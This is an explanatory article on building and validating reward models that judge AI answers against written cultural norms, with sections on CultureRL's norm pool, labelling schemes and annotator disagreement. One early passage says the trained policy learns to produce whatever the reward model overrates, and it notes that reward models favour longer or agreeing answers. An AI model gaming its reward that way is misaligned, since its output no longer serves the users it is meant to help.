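# Scoring AI responses against cultural norms: how the reward model is built and checked against human labels

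## What the reward model is asked to judge

Large language models learn to write by predicting text. Developers then adjust them so that their answers suit their users, and much of that adjustment is reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, the answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. When another model gives the score, they call it the reward model.

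In a typical training step, the policy writes, say, eight answers to one question, and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average slightly more probable and the others slightly less, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The policy gets no reasons for the scores, so it learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model rates too highly by mistake.

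Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the reward model as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents these learned models as the replacement for reward functions that engineers wrote by hand. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the choices, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scoring against cultural norms keeps the reward model but gives it written criteria called norm statements, which are sentences about what people in a given country value, expect or disapprove of.

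### Why use written norms instead of preferences

People who prefer one answer to another rarely say why. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics question site it tends to be the correct one. A reward model trained only on the votes must infer the reasons for them. *RewardAnything* (2025) similarly criticizes ordinary reward models for learning a single, implicit pattern of preference with no stated principle behind it. Wang and colleagues add that a score of −14.5 from a preference-trained model is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and that such models sometimes give high scores to answers that are merely longer or that agree with the user.

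Culture adds another difficulty, because the choices that set one group apart may have little to do with its norms. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that learns reward models for particular cultures from people's choices and gives extra weight to the distinctive ones. Those choices were often about tone, style or depth of explanation. They may well reflect a real cultural difference in how people like to be spoken to, but they don't help much in deciding whether an answer about ageing parents fits what Iraqis expect of adult children.

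Some evidence suggests that explicit criteria work better. Wang and colleagues turned people's written feedback into short yes-or-no principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and trained reward models to decide whether a response satisfies each one. These models could outperform preference-trained models when both had matching data. But two of the three benchmarks mostly test correctness, so the result applies to cultural norms only by analogy.

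Written norms have drawbacks too. A judge with a list of norms cannot account for anything missing from it, and one sentence per topic per country leaves out a lot of disagreement. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn that AI systems fit averages by default and so obscure conflicts between values. A norm statement that records a country's majority answer does the same, but readers can see the statement and object to it. The two approaches can also be combined. *CRISP* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from preference pairs, with an automatic evaluator scoring the candidate responses.

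### CultureRL

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a complete system for training a policy against written norms, largely because collecting question-and-answer data for every culture is expensive. The policy is Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on 500 questions for each of nine countries, including Turkey, Iraq, China and the United States. The norm statements come from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. The judge, which is the model that takes a response and the norm statements and returns a label, is GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. It is prompted rather than trained for the task, and it counts as a reward model only because its labels become the policy's reward. Doing this properly requires writing the norm statements, labelling some responses by hand, building the judge, measuring how well it agrees with people, turning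 its labels into a reward, and testing whether it uses the norm at all or relies on shortcuts.

### The task

The judge receives a question *q*, a response *y*, a country *c* and a set *N* of one or more norm statements for that country. It returns one label:

J(*q*, *y*, *c*, *N*) ∈ {support, contradict, unrelated}

- **Support**: the response sides with a norm statement, through what it recommends or approves of.
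- **Contradict**: the response sides against one.
- **Unrelated**: the response does neither. In CultureRL this covers generic refusals, evasions and answers that miss the point of the question.

When *N* holds several statements, a single label has to cover them all, and in CultureRL one contradiction outweighs any number of supports.

Not every judge sees all four inputs. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of cultural reasoning, comes with a trained classifier called C-Verifier that takes only a response and one norm. This can work when the response is a full paragraph of advice, but a response like "Yes, definitely" can't be judged without the question. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) give their judges the country, the norm, the situation, the question and the response, plus any broader values that go with the norm.

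Their prompt is also a good guide to what judging against a norm involves. The judge must identify the response's main recommendation and compare it with the norm, even if the response mentions neither the norm nor the country. It must take qualifiers into account, so a norm about what people "generally" do is not treated as an absolute rule. It gives no credit for fluency or politeness, and it must not check whether the norm is true or bring in its own beliefs about the country.

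Because of this last rule, a label of support means only that the response agrees with a sentence, not that the response is right about Turkey. If the sentence is wrong, even a perfect judge will reward wrong answers.

The reward model judges free-form answers because models are better at picking a culturally expected answer than at writing one. Having the policy pick from fixed options and checking its choice against a key would be simpler and need no judge, but it would not show whether the policy follows the norm in its own writing. When Arif and colleagues named only the country, three models picked the culturally expected one of two options in 76 to 87% of cases, but the study's judges found only 58 to 75% of the same models' free-form answers in line with the norm. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in two case studies, where a model that had learned from example answers could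 select the country's dominant survey response but did not keep to it in open conversation.

### The older task behind it

The three labels come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs for this task, mostly by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photo without the photo. Given a caption about two dogs running through a field, a worker wrote one caption that was definitely true of the same photo (entailment, e.g. there are animals outdoors), one that might be true (neutral, e.g. some puppies are after a stick) and one that was definitely false (contradiction, e.g. the pets are on a couch). The judge's task is nearly the same, with the response in place of the first caption and the norm statement in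 place of the second.

Bowman and colleagues faced a difficulty that also applies to norm judging. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. They mostly avoided this problem by tying each pair of sentences to a single photo. In norm judging, the question and the country have to establish that the answer and the norm are about the same thing. For example, an answer about how Danes guard their free time does not contradict a norm about Turkey.

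An annotator's country can affect the label even in ordinary inference. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, had workers in the United States and India label the same sentence pairs. For one pair, workers judged whether a customer who left a tip was satisfied with the service. A tip is weak evidence of satisfaction where tipping is customary and stronger evidence where it is optional. When both groups had a majority label for a pair, those labels differed about 30% of the time.

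The labels need a bigger change when the second sentence is about what people ought to do. A response can't make "work should come first" true in the way a photo can make a caption true; it can only agree or disagree. CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023), who compared American and Chinese norms in *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, therefore redefined the labels by attitude. Entailment means that two norms express similar attitudes towards an action, contradiction means that they express opposite attitudes, and "no relation" covers everything else. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) notes that the sentences in Bowman's corpus are descriptions in the present tense, a serious limitation for contracts, which are full of modal verbs. The same limitation applies to norm statements, which use modal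 verbs such as "should" and "may".

Judging attitude also requires separating fact from opinion, which plain inference can treat as one. A norm statement based on a country's survey results contains both the fact that most respondents agreed with an opinion and the opinion itself. A response that reports "most people there put work first" entails the fact but takes no position on the opinion. In the photo-caption task, this would clearly be entailment, but a norm judge needs a policy on whether describing a norm counts as supporting it.

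Sorensen and colleagues' model, Kaleido, first predicts whether a value is relevant to an action, then whether the value supports or opposes it. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, economic well-being is irrelevant, honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it. The three-label task combines these two judgments, so "unrelated" can mean either that the norm is irrelevant to the question or that the response takes no side.

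### One Turkish norm, three answers

One of CultureRL's norm statements for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Zhao and colleagues pair it with a question about whether work is the main part of life, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on language models. The three answers below are invented for illustration.

- **Support**: "Yes. Finish your work first, and let your free time be whatever is left."
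- **Contradict**: "No. Keep your evenings for yourself, and turn down extra hours if the job starts to eat into them."
- **Unrelated**: "A forty-hour job fills a little under a quarter of the 168 hours in a week."

The supporting answer never mentions Turkey, but it counts as supporting because it puts work ahead of spare time, as the norm does. Merely praising hard work would be weaker support, since a person can admire hard work and still put spare time first. The third answer neither supports nor opposes the norm, but it is on topic, so the label "unrelated" is slightly misleading.

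It is harder to judge an answer that takes no side, such as "Some people put work first and others put leisure first, and either is fine." Its label depends on whose labeling scheme the judge follows.

| Scheme | What the judge compares | For / against | The remaining label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | a value and an action | supports / opposes | either: depends on context |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | an American and a Chinese norm | entailment / contradiction | no relation: no applicable norm |
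| *CultureForest* | a response and one norm | satisfy / violate | neutral: neither strictly compliant nor explicitly in violation |
| Arif and colleagues | a response and one norm, in a situation | aligned / misaligned | partially aligned: mixed or weakened advice, or no usable answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | a response and a set of norms | supports / contradicts | unrelated: refusals, evasions, missed intent |

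Arif and colleagues would call the answer "either is fine" partially aligned; their prompt includes a nearly identical case, about whether a guest should bring a gift. CH-Wang and colleagues would be more likely to call it a contradiction. In their prompt's worked example, the American norm is that you should attend a friend's wedding, and the Chinese norm is that the friend will understand if you cannot. They label this pair a contradiction, although the Chinese norm is only more relaxed. In CultureRL, the judge might treat the answer as evasive and label it unrelated. But the answer plainly denies that work should *always* come first, so a judge that reads it literally could call it a contradiction and penalise it.

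The problem of description appears in an example that CultureRL presents as a success. In it, Zhao and colleagues' Turkish policy reports a strong emphasis on hard work in Turkish culture and concludes that work is typically a significant part of life there. The answer is printed next to two norm statements, the one about spare time and another that hard work usually brings a better life. But the answer describes Turkey without recommending anything, and it never mentions spare time. A lenient judge would label it "support", but a strict one looking only at the norm about spare time could fairly label it "unrelated", and the policy would then get no reward for it.

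## Choosing and writing the norm statements

Some of the trouble with the Turkish answers comes from the norm statement. It contains the word "always", it doesn't specify whose work should come first, and it began as a survey question that wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

### From survey answers to sentences

Zhao and colleagues turn World Values Survey answers into CultureRL's norm pool, the full collection of norm statements, in five steps:

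1. They group the answers by country and find the prevailing answer to each question.
2. They keep a question only if the prevailing answers differ, for example because most people in one country agree and most people in another disagree.
3. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, checks whether each remaining question has a close connection to themes such as gender roles, family obligations or moral permissibility. This leaves 62 questions.
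4. They shorten each question to a concept. The question about putting work before spare time becomes "Work prioritization over leisure". An embedding model then converts each concept into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the concepts into eight groups, such as religion and work ethics.
5. For each country, they join the concept to the country's dominant answer to make a sentence.

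With one sentence per question, each of the nine countries has 62 statements, for 558 in total. CultureRL finds the cluster nearest to the training question and shows the judge only the relevant country's statements from that cluster, about eight on average instead of all 62. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this worked better than picking the five most similar statements.

The second step removes everything that the countries agree on, so the policy earns no reward for respecting norms that all nine share. It also depends only on which side has the majority in each country, not on the size of that majority. A question with 95% agreement in one country and 55% in another could therefore drop out, because most people agree in both. One with 52% and 48% might stay, depending on how big a difference the filter requires.

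Zhao and colleagues print four quite different kinds of survey statement next to their example answers. One is about a duty, with Iraqis strongly agreeing that adult children should provide long-term care for their parents. Another, from Turkey, ranks work above spare time. A second Turkish statement, that hard work usually brings a better life, is a belief about how the world works. A second Iraqi statement, that family is very important "in my life", is a personal priority. About 89% of Americans also call family very important, so it is hard to see how that question would pass the second step. It may be only an illustration.

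### Norms from the Cultural Atlas

*CultureForest* starts from norms already written down in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that explains the customs of other countries to the Australian public. The website's entries draw on community interviews and are checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics, according to *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the same website.

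Each norm in *CultureForest* has a country, a domain and a topic, such as Afghanistan, business culture and meetings. Every question in the benchmark uses three norms with the same country, domain and topic, so that they can plausibly apply in one scene. The three must also come from different clusters, which keeps them from repeating each other.

Each norm also has a strictness label. *CultureForest* illustrates the difference with the Muslim ban on pork, which is strict, and the Chinese custom of eating with chopsticks, which people can drop in a steakhouse. Three language models answer "yes", "sometimes" or "no" to whether breaking the norm is ever acceptable in that country. If all three answer "no", the norm counts as strict. If any model answers "yes", the norm is labelled "yes" and removed. All other combinations give "sometimes". Each question needs at least one strict norm, and strict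 norms weigh more in the final score.

Nobody from the country takes part in this labelling, which is a weakness. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well four leading models predict such differences. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours are in 10 situations, and the models estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were more permissive, with an average correlation with the real ratings of between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. *CultureForest* used other models, and deciding whether a norm allows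 exceptions is a somewhat different task from predicting a rating, but its strictness labels probably still vary too little from country to country.

The Atlas norms have a clear advantage over survey statements because they are specific. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo turn the etiquette pages for 75 countries into short stories about people who follow or break the customs. Each story comes with a rule of thumb (in India, pass objects with the right hand or both hands) and a more abstract value (respect for others and their beliefs). Models then judged whether the character's behaviour was acceptable. Even the best models scored below 82% with the rule in the prompt, and below 60% with only the value and the country. People scored above 90% in both cases. A model judge will therefore probably do better with a concrete rule than with a statement like "family is very important".

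Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found another reason to go beyond surveys. They trained a separate version of a model for each of ten cultures, then tested every version on recognising offensive language in all ten. If the training captures real differences between cultures, each version should do best on its own culture. Their distinctiveness score is 1 when this always happens. A Llama model scored 0.76 after training on World Values Survey data alone and 0.89 after training that also included NormAd's situations. Two other models gained only 0.02 each. These models learned from examples rather than from a judge's scores, so the result applies only indirectly to CultureRL.

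### Norms from benchmarks and from models

Reusing norms from existing benchmarks is quicker than writing new ones. *CRISP* collects 1,636 of them: 734 from CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, 177 from FORK, a test about food, and 725 from NormAd. A DeepSeek model extracted them and put them into a standard form. But a quiz question about what people usually eat can have a correct answer even when there is no rule that people should eat it.

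Reuse also makes the sources overlap. The NormAd norms, which make up 44% of the total, derive from the Cultural Atlas. So do the norms in *CultureForest*, which *CRISP* uses as an outside test of its reward model. Doing well on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with norms from an unrelated source.

Language models can also write the norms themselves. In a method called CNCA, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had reasoning models do this for 18 countries, with three different amounts of information:

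- only a topic, such as religious values
- the topic and five survey questions, with the country's most common answer to each
- the topic and the same five questions, with all the answers in order of popularity

When the model has survey answers, it writes one norm per question and then a broader norm that sums them up. The norms go into the prompt when the model answers other questions from the same survey. For the largest model tested, norms based on the most common answers raised the alignment score by 2.69 points, from 65.55 to 68.24. Norms based on the topic alone added 0.85 points, and norms based on the ranked answers added 0.39. The two smaller models gained 1.67 and 0.44 points from norms based on the most common answers.

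When the model summarises a norm into a broader one, it can drop a qualifier. In one example, a norm for the United States is that the majority of Americans believe in life after death. The broader norm is that "Americans" hold and express core religious beliefs, with no mention of a majority.

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write norms. They started from 610 existing norms covering 124 countries and regions. For each of 340 norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenes: one where someone is about to act, one where someone follows the norm, and one where someone breaks it. For the other 270, it wrote only the scene where someone breaks the norm. The norm-writing model then learned to recover the norm from the scene, which should teach it that a norm stays the same whether or not anyone obeys it. Automatic reviews checked that each target norm kept the conditions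 of the original and added no unsupported claims.

A second model then reads the generated norms and answers the user. On SafeWorld, a benchmark of cultural questions, 76.8% of its answers contained at least one of the benchmark's expected norms, compared with 72.7% when the generator had no special training and 52.4% with no norms at all. Looking up norms in the training data instead gave 50.9% at best, slightly worse than using no norms, so a genuine norm seems to help little if it doesn't fit the situation. The benefit of the special training is less certain, because when people scored the answers to 50 of the scenarios, an untrained generator with three worked examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one (75% against 73%).

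Zhang and colleagues use their norms as advice in a prompt, as CNCA mostly does. A made-up norm would do more damage in a reward than in a prompt, because training would keep pushing the policy towards it.

### Is a majority opinion a norm?

The main objection to CultureRL's norm pool is that a survey majority shows only that people share an opinion. Even if most Turks agree that work should come first, they may not think badly of a colleague who goes home at five. Norms usually involve approval or disapproval of behaviour, which the survey question about work doesn't measure. The ratings that Eriksson and colleagues used come closer, because people rated a particular behaviour in a particular setting. A general question about the value of laughter wouldn't show that laughing is fine at a party but out of place at a funeral.

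In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires about their values and stated which values should take priority in concrete situations. The questionnaires were only weakly informative about those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. The questionnaires measure broad value dimensions, so some more specific World Values Survey questions, like the one about caring for parents, may be more informative.

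The objection also concerns people outside the majority. Imagine a country where 55% agree that work should always come first and 45% disagree. CultureRL's method would produce a statement that people there agree, the same statement it would produce for a split of 95 to 5. An answer favouring work then earns +1 and an answer favouring leisure earns −1, although nearly half the country prefers the second answer. Two people picked at random there would disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time.

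If a randomly chosen resident scored each answer instead, giving +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, the answer in favour of work would average 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With a 95 to 5 split, it would average 0.90. Under the norm statement, it scores 1 in both cases.

The problem gets worse if the survey offers degrees of agreement. Suppose 27% strongly agree, 28% agree, 12% disagree and 33% strongly disagree. The most common answer is "strongly disagree", so a statement built from it would contradict the 55% who agree. CultureRL may have this problem, since wordings like "I strongly agree" suggest that it uses the most common answer rather than adding up each side.

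The 45% may also be a recognisable group, such as the young or the less religious. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, in Europe, a person's country and a set of personal characteristics explained similar amounts of the variation in how well language models' answers matched that person's values. This suggests that a single profile per country misses a lot, although the finding is about how well models match people rather than about opinions directly.

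Majority statements give training the definite target it needs to score each answer. They are also easy to write and to check against the survey, and an assistant that answered every question with percentages would be tiresome. CultureRL's results offer some support for using them. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely their models' answers matched each country's full spread of survey answers, with 100 for a perfect match. Training on Iraqi norms raised the score for Iraq from 70.80 to 86.35, and training on American norms raised the United States score from 74.37 to 76.72. Aiming at the majority answer therefore did not pull the models away from the overall distribution. But this evidence is limited because the norms and the test come from the same survey, and even a crude target can help a small model that starts out far from a country's opinions.

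CNCA also seems to support the reply, since the most common answers helped more than the ranked ones. Wang, Zhu and Sang suggest that the extra answers acted as noise. However, they count only the most common answer as correct, so information about the other answers could hardly have improved their results.

The reply is convincing for lopsided questions but much less so for close ones. One way to keep more of the information is to preserve the proportions. Yao and colleagues retain each participant's judgments and define cultural alignment as matching the distribution of judgments in a community. By that definition, about 55 of every 100 answers in the invented country should favour work. A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot check this, so the target has to apply to a whole set of answers. Shrinking the reward to 0.10 doesn't solve the problem, because training compares answers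 to the same question and the answer favouring work still scores higher in every comparison. A simpler option is to leave close questions out of the pool.

Almost everyone in a country may follow a custom without minding when others don't, so a norm that most people follow is not necessarily strict. The strictness label in *CultureForest* would be better if it were based on asking people in the country how they would react if someone broke the norm.

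Stating the conditions could resolve some of the disagreement. Perhaps many of the 45% would put work first if their family needed the money. A statement based on concrete situations could capture this, which a survey question that gives no circumstances can't do.

### Universal and culture-specific norms

Whoever builds a norm pool also needs to decide whom each norm applies to. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels 975 norms as universal and 2,348 as specific to one of 49 countries. For example, it labels the ban on torture as universal and the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls a funeral rite, as specific to China. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidates, and a norm was kept if at least two confirmed its label and it was not a duplicate.

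Models make errors in both directions when judging whether a norm is universal or culture-specific. When 21 models labelled the norms, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal ones culture-specific, while no model called more than 8% of the culture-specific ones universal. But when asked whether a norm belongs to a particular country, the worst model linked a third of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country. That figure is probably too high, because one of the wrong countries was always from the norm's own region, and neighbours share customs, such as the chopstick rule, which also holds in Japan.

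CultureRL does not label any norms as universal. Its filter removes questions on which all countries agree, and the local majority decides the norm for every remaining question. If most people in a country wanted to deny some group a basic right, the pool would contain a statement saying so, and the judge would reward answers that supported it. Labelling some norms as universal would prevent a local majority from overriding them. But many norms are partly universal and partly local, so two labels are too few. For example, people nearly everywhere think that someone should look after ageing parents, but they differ on who should do it and how much that person owes.

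### Writing a usable statement

Many of these problems are visible in the wording of a statement, which should make only one claim. *CultureForest* calls its norms "atomic", but its Afghan norm about physical contact is six sentences long and includes several exceptions. In the matching question, a young man greets his female cousin at a family gathering in a private home, and one of the options counted as wrong has him briefly touch her shoulder. The norm rules out contact between men and women after a handshake, but it also permits friendly touching among family at home, so a judge could defend labeling that option right or wrong.

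A statement should also name the people it applies to. The Iraqi norm about caring for parents assigns the duty to adult children. The Turkish norm about work doesn't specify a group, so the judge has to guess whether it covers students, pensioners or the parents of a newborn. A statement should include its conditions for the same reason. If forks are fine at a steakhouse, a norm about chopsticks needs to mention that exception.

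Finally, it should be clear what would contradict the statement. One Afghan norm in *CultureForest* is that bargaining is an acceptable and common way to negotiate. Advice to pay the asking price doesn't contradict this, since nobody has to bargain, but an answer that condemned bargaining would. NormAd has a similar rule for Mexico, that it is okay to compliment the food whether or not you like it. Responses can easily be labeled as supporting permissions like these but are almost never labeled as contradicting them, so including such norms raises the reward without giving the policy much to learn from.

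By these standards, the Turkish statement might become "Most people in Turkey think that an employed adult should put work before spare time." This would be easier to judge, but the data don't support it, because the survey question was about work in general, not about employed adults. Getting the people and the conditions right would mean asking people in Turkey again, and CultureRL was built in large part to avoid that kind of expense.

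## Labelling responses by hand, and why value-laden text is hard to label

People have to label some responses by hand before researchers can check a judge's labels. A human label is the label one person gives to a response and a norm. Researchers compare the judge's label for each response with a single reference label, which may be one person's label or the result of a vote or discussion.

For CultureRL, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct answer 101 training examples. They labelled each answer against all the Chinese norm statements together, which makes the task difficult. An answer was marked 1 if it supported the norms, −1 if it contradicted them and 0 if it was unrelated.

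### What the annotator does

Arif and colleagues had three annotators label 35 responses each. All three labelled the same 20, which shows how far people agree. The other 15 were different for each person, so the annotators labelled 65 responses in total. Each annotator saw the same information as the judges. The researchers hid the judges' labels, the name of the model that wrote the response, and what that model had read about the norm. An annotator who knew that a model had received a false norm would probably look harder for mistakes.

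The decision breaks down into smaller questions, and it helps to ask them in a fixed order:

1. Does the response answer the question?
2. Does the norm bear on that answer?
3. What does the response recommend in the end?
4. Does the recommendation agree or conflict with the norm?

If the annotator answers "no" to either of the first two questions, the label is "unrelated". Recording which question got the "no" takes almost no effort, and it makes it possible to tell a refusal from a good answer about something else later. The third question makes the annotator read the response before comparing it with anything. Huang and Yang found that some of their workers gave definite labels to statements that had nothing to do with the text, because the statements themselves touched on strong customs.

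Annotators can label a response against one norm at a time or against a whole set. China has 62 statements in CultureRL's norm pool, so labelling 101 answers one norm at a time would take 6,262 judgments, most of them obviously "unrelated". Giving each answer a single label for the whole set takes only 101 judgments, but the annotator has to keep all 62 statements in mind and notice any conflict, because a single conflict decides the label.

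The label also depends on the length of the list. If an answer had a 2% chance of conflicting with each statement, independently of the others, it would conflict with at least one statement about 15% of the time for a list of eight and about 71% of the time for a list of 62. Real statements aren't independent and most have nothing to do with the question, so the true gap is smaller. Still, a longer list alone can change an answer's label from "support" to "contradict". During training, CultureRL's judge is given about eight statements, so human labels based on all 62 don't quite match its task. *CultureForest* avoids the problem by using one norm per label, which requires only three judgments per response because each question has three norms.

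If two annotators disagree, they show that a response is hard to label, but neither has a majority. With three annotators, two can outvote the third, though if there are three labels to choose from, each may pick a different one. Huang and Yang collected at least five labels for every pair of sentences and still needed an extra outcome, "Diverge", for pairs with no majority. Annotators can instead discuss the response, often with a senior person in charge. Discussion can reveal that someone misread a sentence, which a vote can't, but the most confident annotator may also win the argument.

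### Hard cases

Arif and colleagues' prompt for their judges can also serve as a labelling guide, since it shows how to label several of the most common cases. Their human annotators chose among the same three labels: aligned, partially aligned and misaligned. Most of the made-up answers below concern the Turkish norm about work and spare time or the Iraqi norm about caring for parents.

Some answers describe a norm without endorsing it. A user in Istanbul asks whether to take a weekend shift, and the model replies, "Most people in Turkey put work first." If the user had asked what people there expect, this reply would be a direct answer and would support the norm. Here it gives a fact but no advice, so "unrelated" seems the better label. Arif and colleagues' guide allows either label, because the choice depends on the response's main "recommendation, expectation, or interpretation". Their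 second prompt, for recording how a response treats a claim about a custom, handles this better because it has one field for the behaviour the response recommends and another for whether the response presents that behaviour as the country's custom. Human annotators could fill in the same two fields.

A response can also describe a norm in order to criticise it, as in "Most people in Turkey put work first, and they burn out by forty." *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring news and social media posts on values such as peace and justice, gives a negative score to content that includes something in line with a value but opposes it, and a positive score to content that shows a violation in order to condemn it. By this rule, the answer about burnout counts as contradicting the norm.

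Balanced answers are common. When the models in Arif and colleagues' study were given only the country, the judges rated between 9 and 18% of their free-form answers partially aligned. Under the guide, labellers judge an answer by its final recommendation. "Some families hire a carer and others do it themselves, but if you can manage it, keep your father at home" is aligned, even though it starts by presenting both options. If the answer stopped before "but", it would be partially aligned. Advice to ask a relative or see what others do would also be partially aligned, unless asking is itself the custom.

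Arif and colleagues also read 60 partially aligned answers to find what was wrong. In 36, the expected behaviour was missing. In 14 it was presented as optional, 8 recommended something else, and 2 broke off before the end. If the only labels were "support", "contradict" and "unrelated", answers that left out the behaviour would usually be "unrelated". Answers that present it as optional are harder to label, because listing two views is different from approving both. "Some people do this and some do that" endorses neither view, whereas "either is fine" implies that an Iraqi son has no duty to his parents. A labelling guide could reasonably count the first as unrelated and the second as a contradiction, as long as it states this rule explicitly.

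Papers differ on how to label refusals. CultureRL counts them as unrelated, and *CultureForest*'s neutral label likewise covers anything too vague to decide, but Arif and colleagues label a response with no usable answer as partially aligned. This does no harm in their main results, which count only the share of aligned answers, but a reward that gave half marks for partial alignment would score a refusal as highly as half-right advice. Some refusals also express a view on the norm. For example, "I won't help you move your mother into a home while you could care for her yourself" turns down the request and supports the Iraqi norm.

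Conditions make responses harder to label in two ways. The response may add one that the norm lacks, as in "Take the extra shift, unless you're ill." Under Arif and colleagues' guide, practical exceptions like this don't change the label. In one of its worked examples, the response tells a guest to accept a drink unless there is a practical reason not to, and it still counts as aligned. But any exception conflicts with a literal reading of a norm that work should *always* come first. It helps to check whether the exception applies to this user. If the user has just mentioned a fever, "unless you're ill" means "stay at home", and the label flips. The response may also drop a condition that the norm has. If arriving a little late is the custom for informal visits, advice to arrive late for everything may be only partially aligned.

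Sometimes a response gives the expected advice for a reason that people in the country would reject: "Look after your father at home. A nursing home would eat up your inheritance." The action matches the Iraqi norm, but the motive is nearly the opposite of duty. Arif and colleagues attach broader values to some norms, such as caring for people close to you, and advice based on priorities that conflict with those values is downgraded to partially aligned. But they also have a rule that values can't override a clear match in behaviour, so two careful annotators could label this answer differently. Only 3,495 of their 9,261 records have values attached.

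*CRISP* assesses the reason separately. One model scores how appropriate the behaviour is, and a second judges whether the answer and its rationale rest on the norm. People labelling by hand could answer a similar yes-or-no question, which would be useful even when the reason isn't offensive. In one *CultureForest* case, a businessperson in Nepal tries to renegotiate a price both sides have already agreed on. A model labelled this inappropriate, citing general business ethics and not the Nepali norm. The verdict is correct, but it is no evidence that the model has learned anything about Nepal.

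An answer can also fit one norm and break another. For example, "Put your job first, but don't expect a better life from it, because that takes connections" supports the Turkish norm about spare time and contradicts the one about hard work bringing a better life. With a single label for both norms, CultureRL counts this answer as a contradiction, and the label doesn't show that the answer also supported a norm. Labelling each norm separately records both results and allows a later decision about how to combine them.

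### Why people disagree

Even with a good guide, people label some responses differently, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Carelessness is the simplest problem. Asking the same question twice exposes some of it, because a careless rater is likely to answer differently the second time. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar did this in a trial round for *DIASAFETY-CC*, a study of how Nigerians and Indians judge the safety of chatbot replies. They also sent out only about 100 dialogues a day and asked for a written reason for every label. They rejected "The statement is offensive" as a reason, since it doesn't show whether the rater meant the user's statement or the bot's.

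An unclear guide can make careful people disagree. The raters in that study suggested changing "prompt" and "response" to "user prompt" and "bot response", presumably because the originals were easy to mix up. People can also interpret rating scales differently. Arif and colleagues had three people rate how well their benchmark's scenarios reflected a given value, from 1 to 5. One gave the top mark to 69 of 73 scenarios and another to 27 of 70. Their sets only partly overlapped, but a gap this large suggests they had different ideas of what deserves a 5. On scenarios they shared, pairs of annotators gave identical ratings 69% of the time for norms but 47% for values, which are vaguer.

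Other disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully and understands the instructions, because people differ in what they know or value. Huang and Yang's dataset, CALI, has about 2,700 sentence pairs with labels from a pool of 125 workers in the United States and 35 in India. One text advises washing your hand and the spoon, "as you eat the rice dish with it". The word "it" probably means the spoon where people eat rice with a spoon, and the hand where they eat with their hands. In another text, someone asks whether violence is common and is told, "No, it's common." An American is likely to take the "no" as disagreement. Huang and Yang explain that in India it can be a way to avoid an awkward confrontation, even if the speaker then contradicts it.

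Ordinary ambiguity does not seem to explain these differences. Huang and Yang also tested 50 texts from a dataset of ambiguous sentences, where cultural knowledge doesn't help, and found differing labels for only 10% of them. The figure for CALI is about 30%, though it is higher partly because they chose many of the norms because Americans and Indians differ on them.

People from the same country often disagreed too. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several labellers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. For entailment it was 0.58 among the Americans and 0.51 among the Indians, but for neutral it was only 0.37 and 0.29. Neutral corresponds to "unrelated", so the reference labels for a norm judge are probably least reliable for "unrelated" too.

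Much of what CALI captures is a difference in knowledge, which a good guide can partly correct. An American who learns that tipping is optional in India can draw the same conclusion as an Indian would about a customer who left no tip. But telling annotators what other people value doesn't make them share those values, so the task must depend as little as possible on the annotators' own.

### How much the rater's country matters

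Safety labels can change a lot when raters use their own standards. Ajayi and colleagues had three Nigerians and three Indians relabel 1,095 short dialogues from an English dataset that Western raters had labelled. The number of dialogues labelled unsafe rose from 501 to 959.

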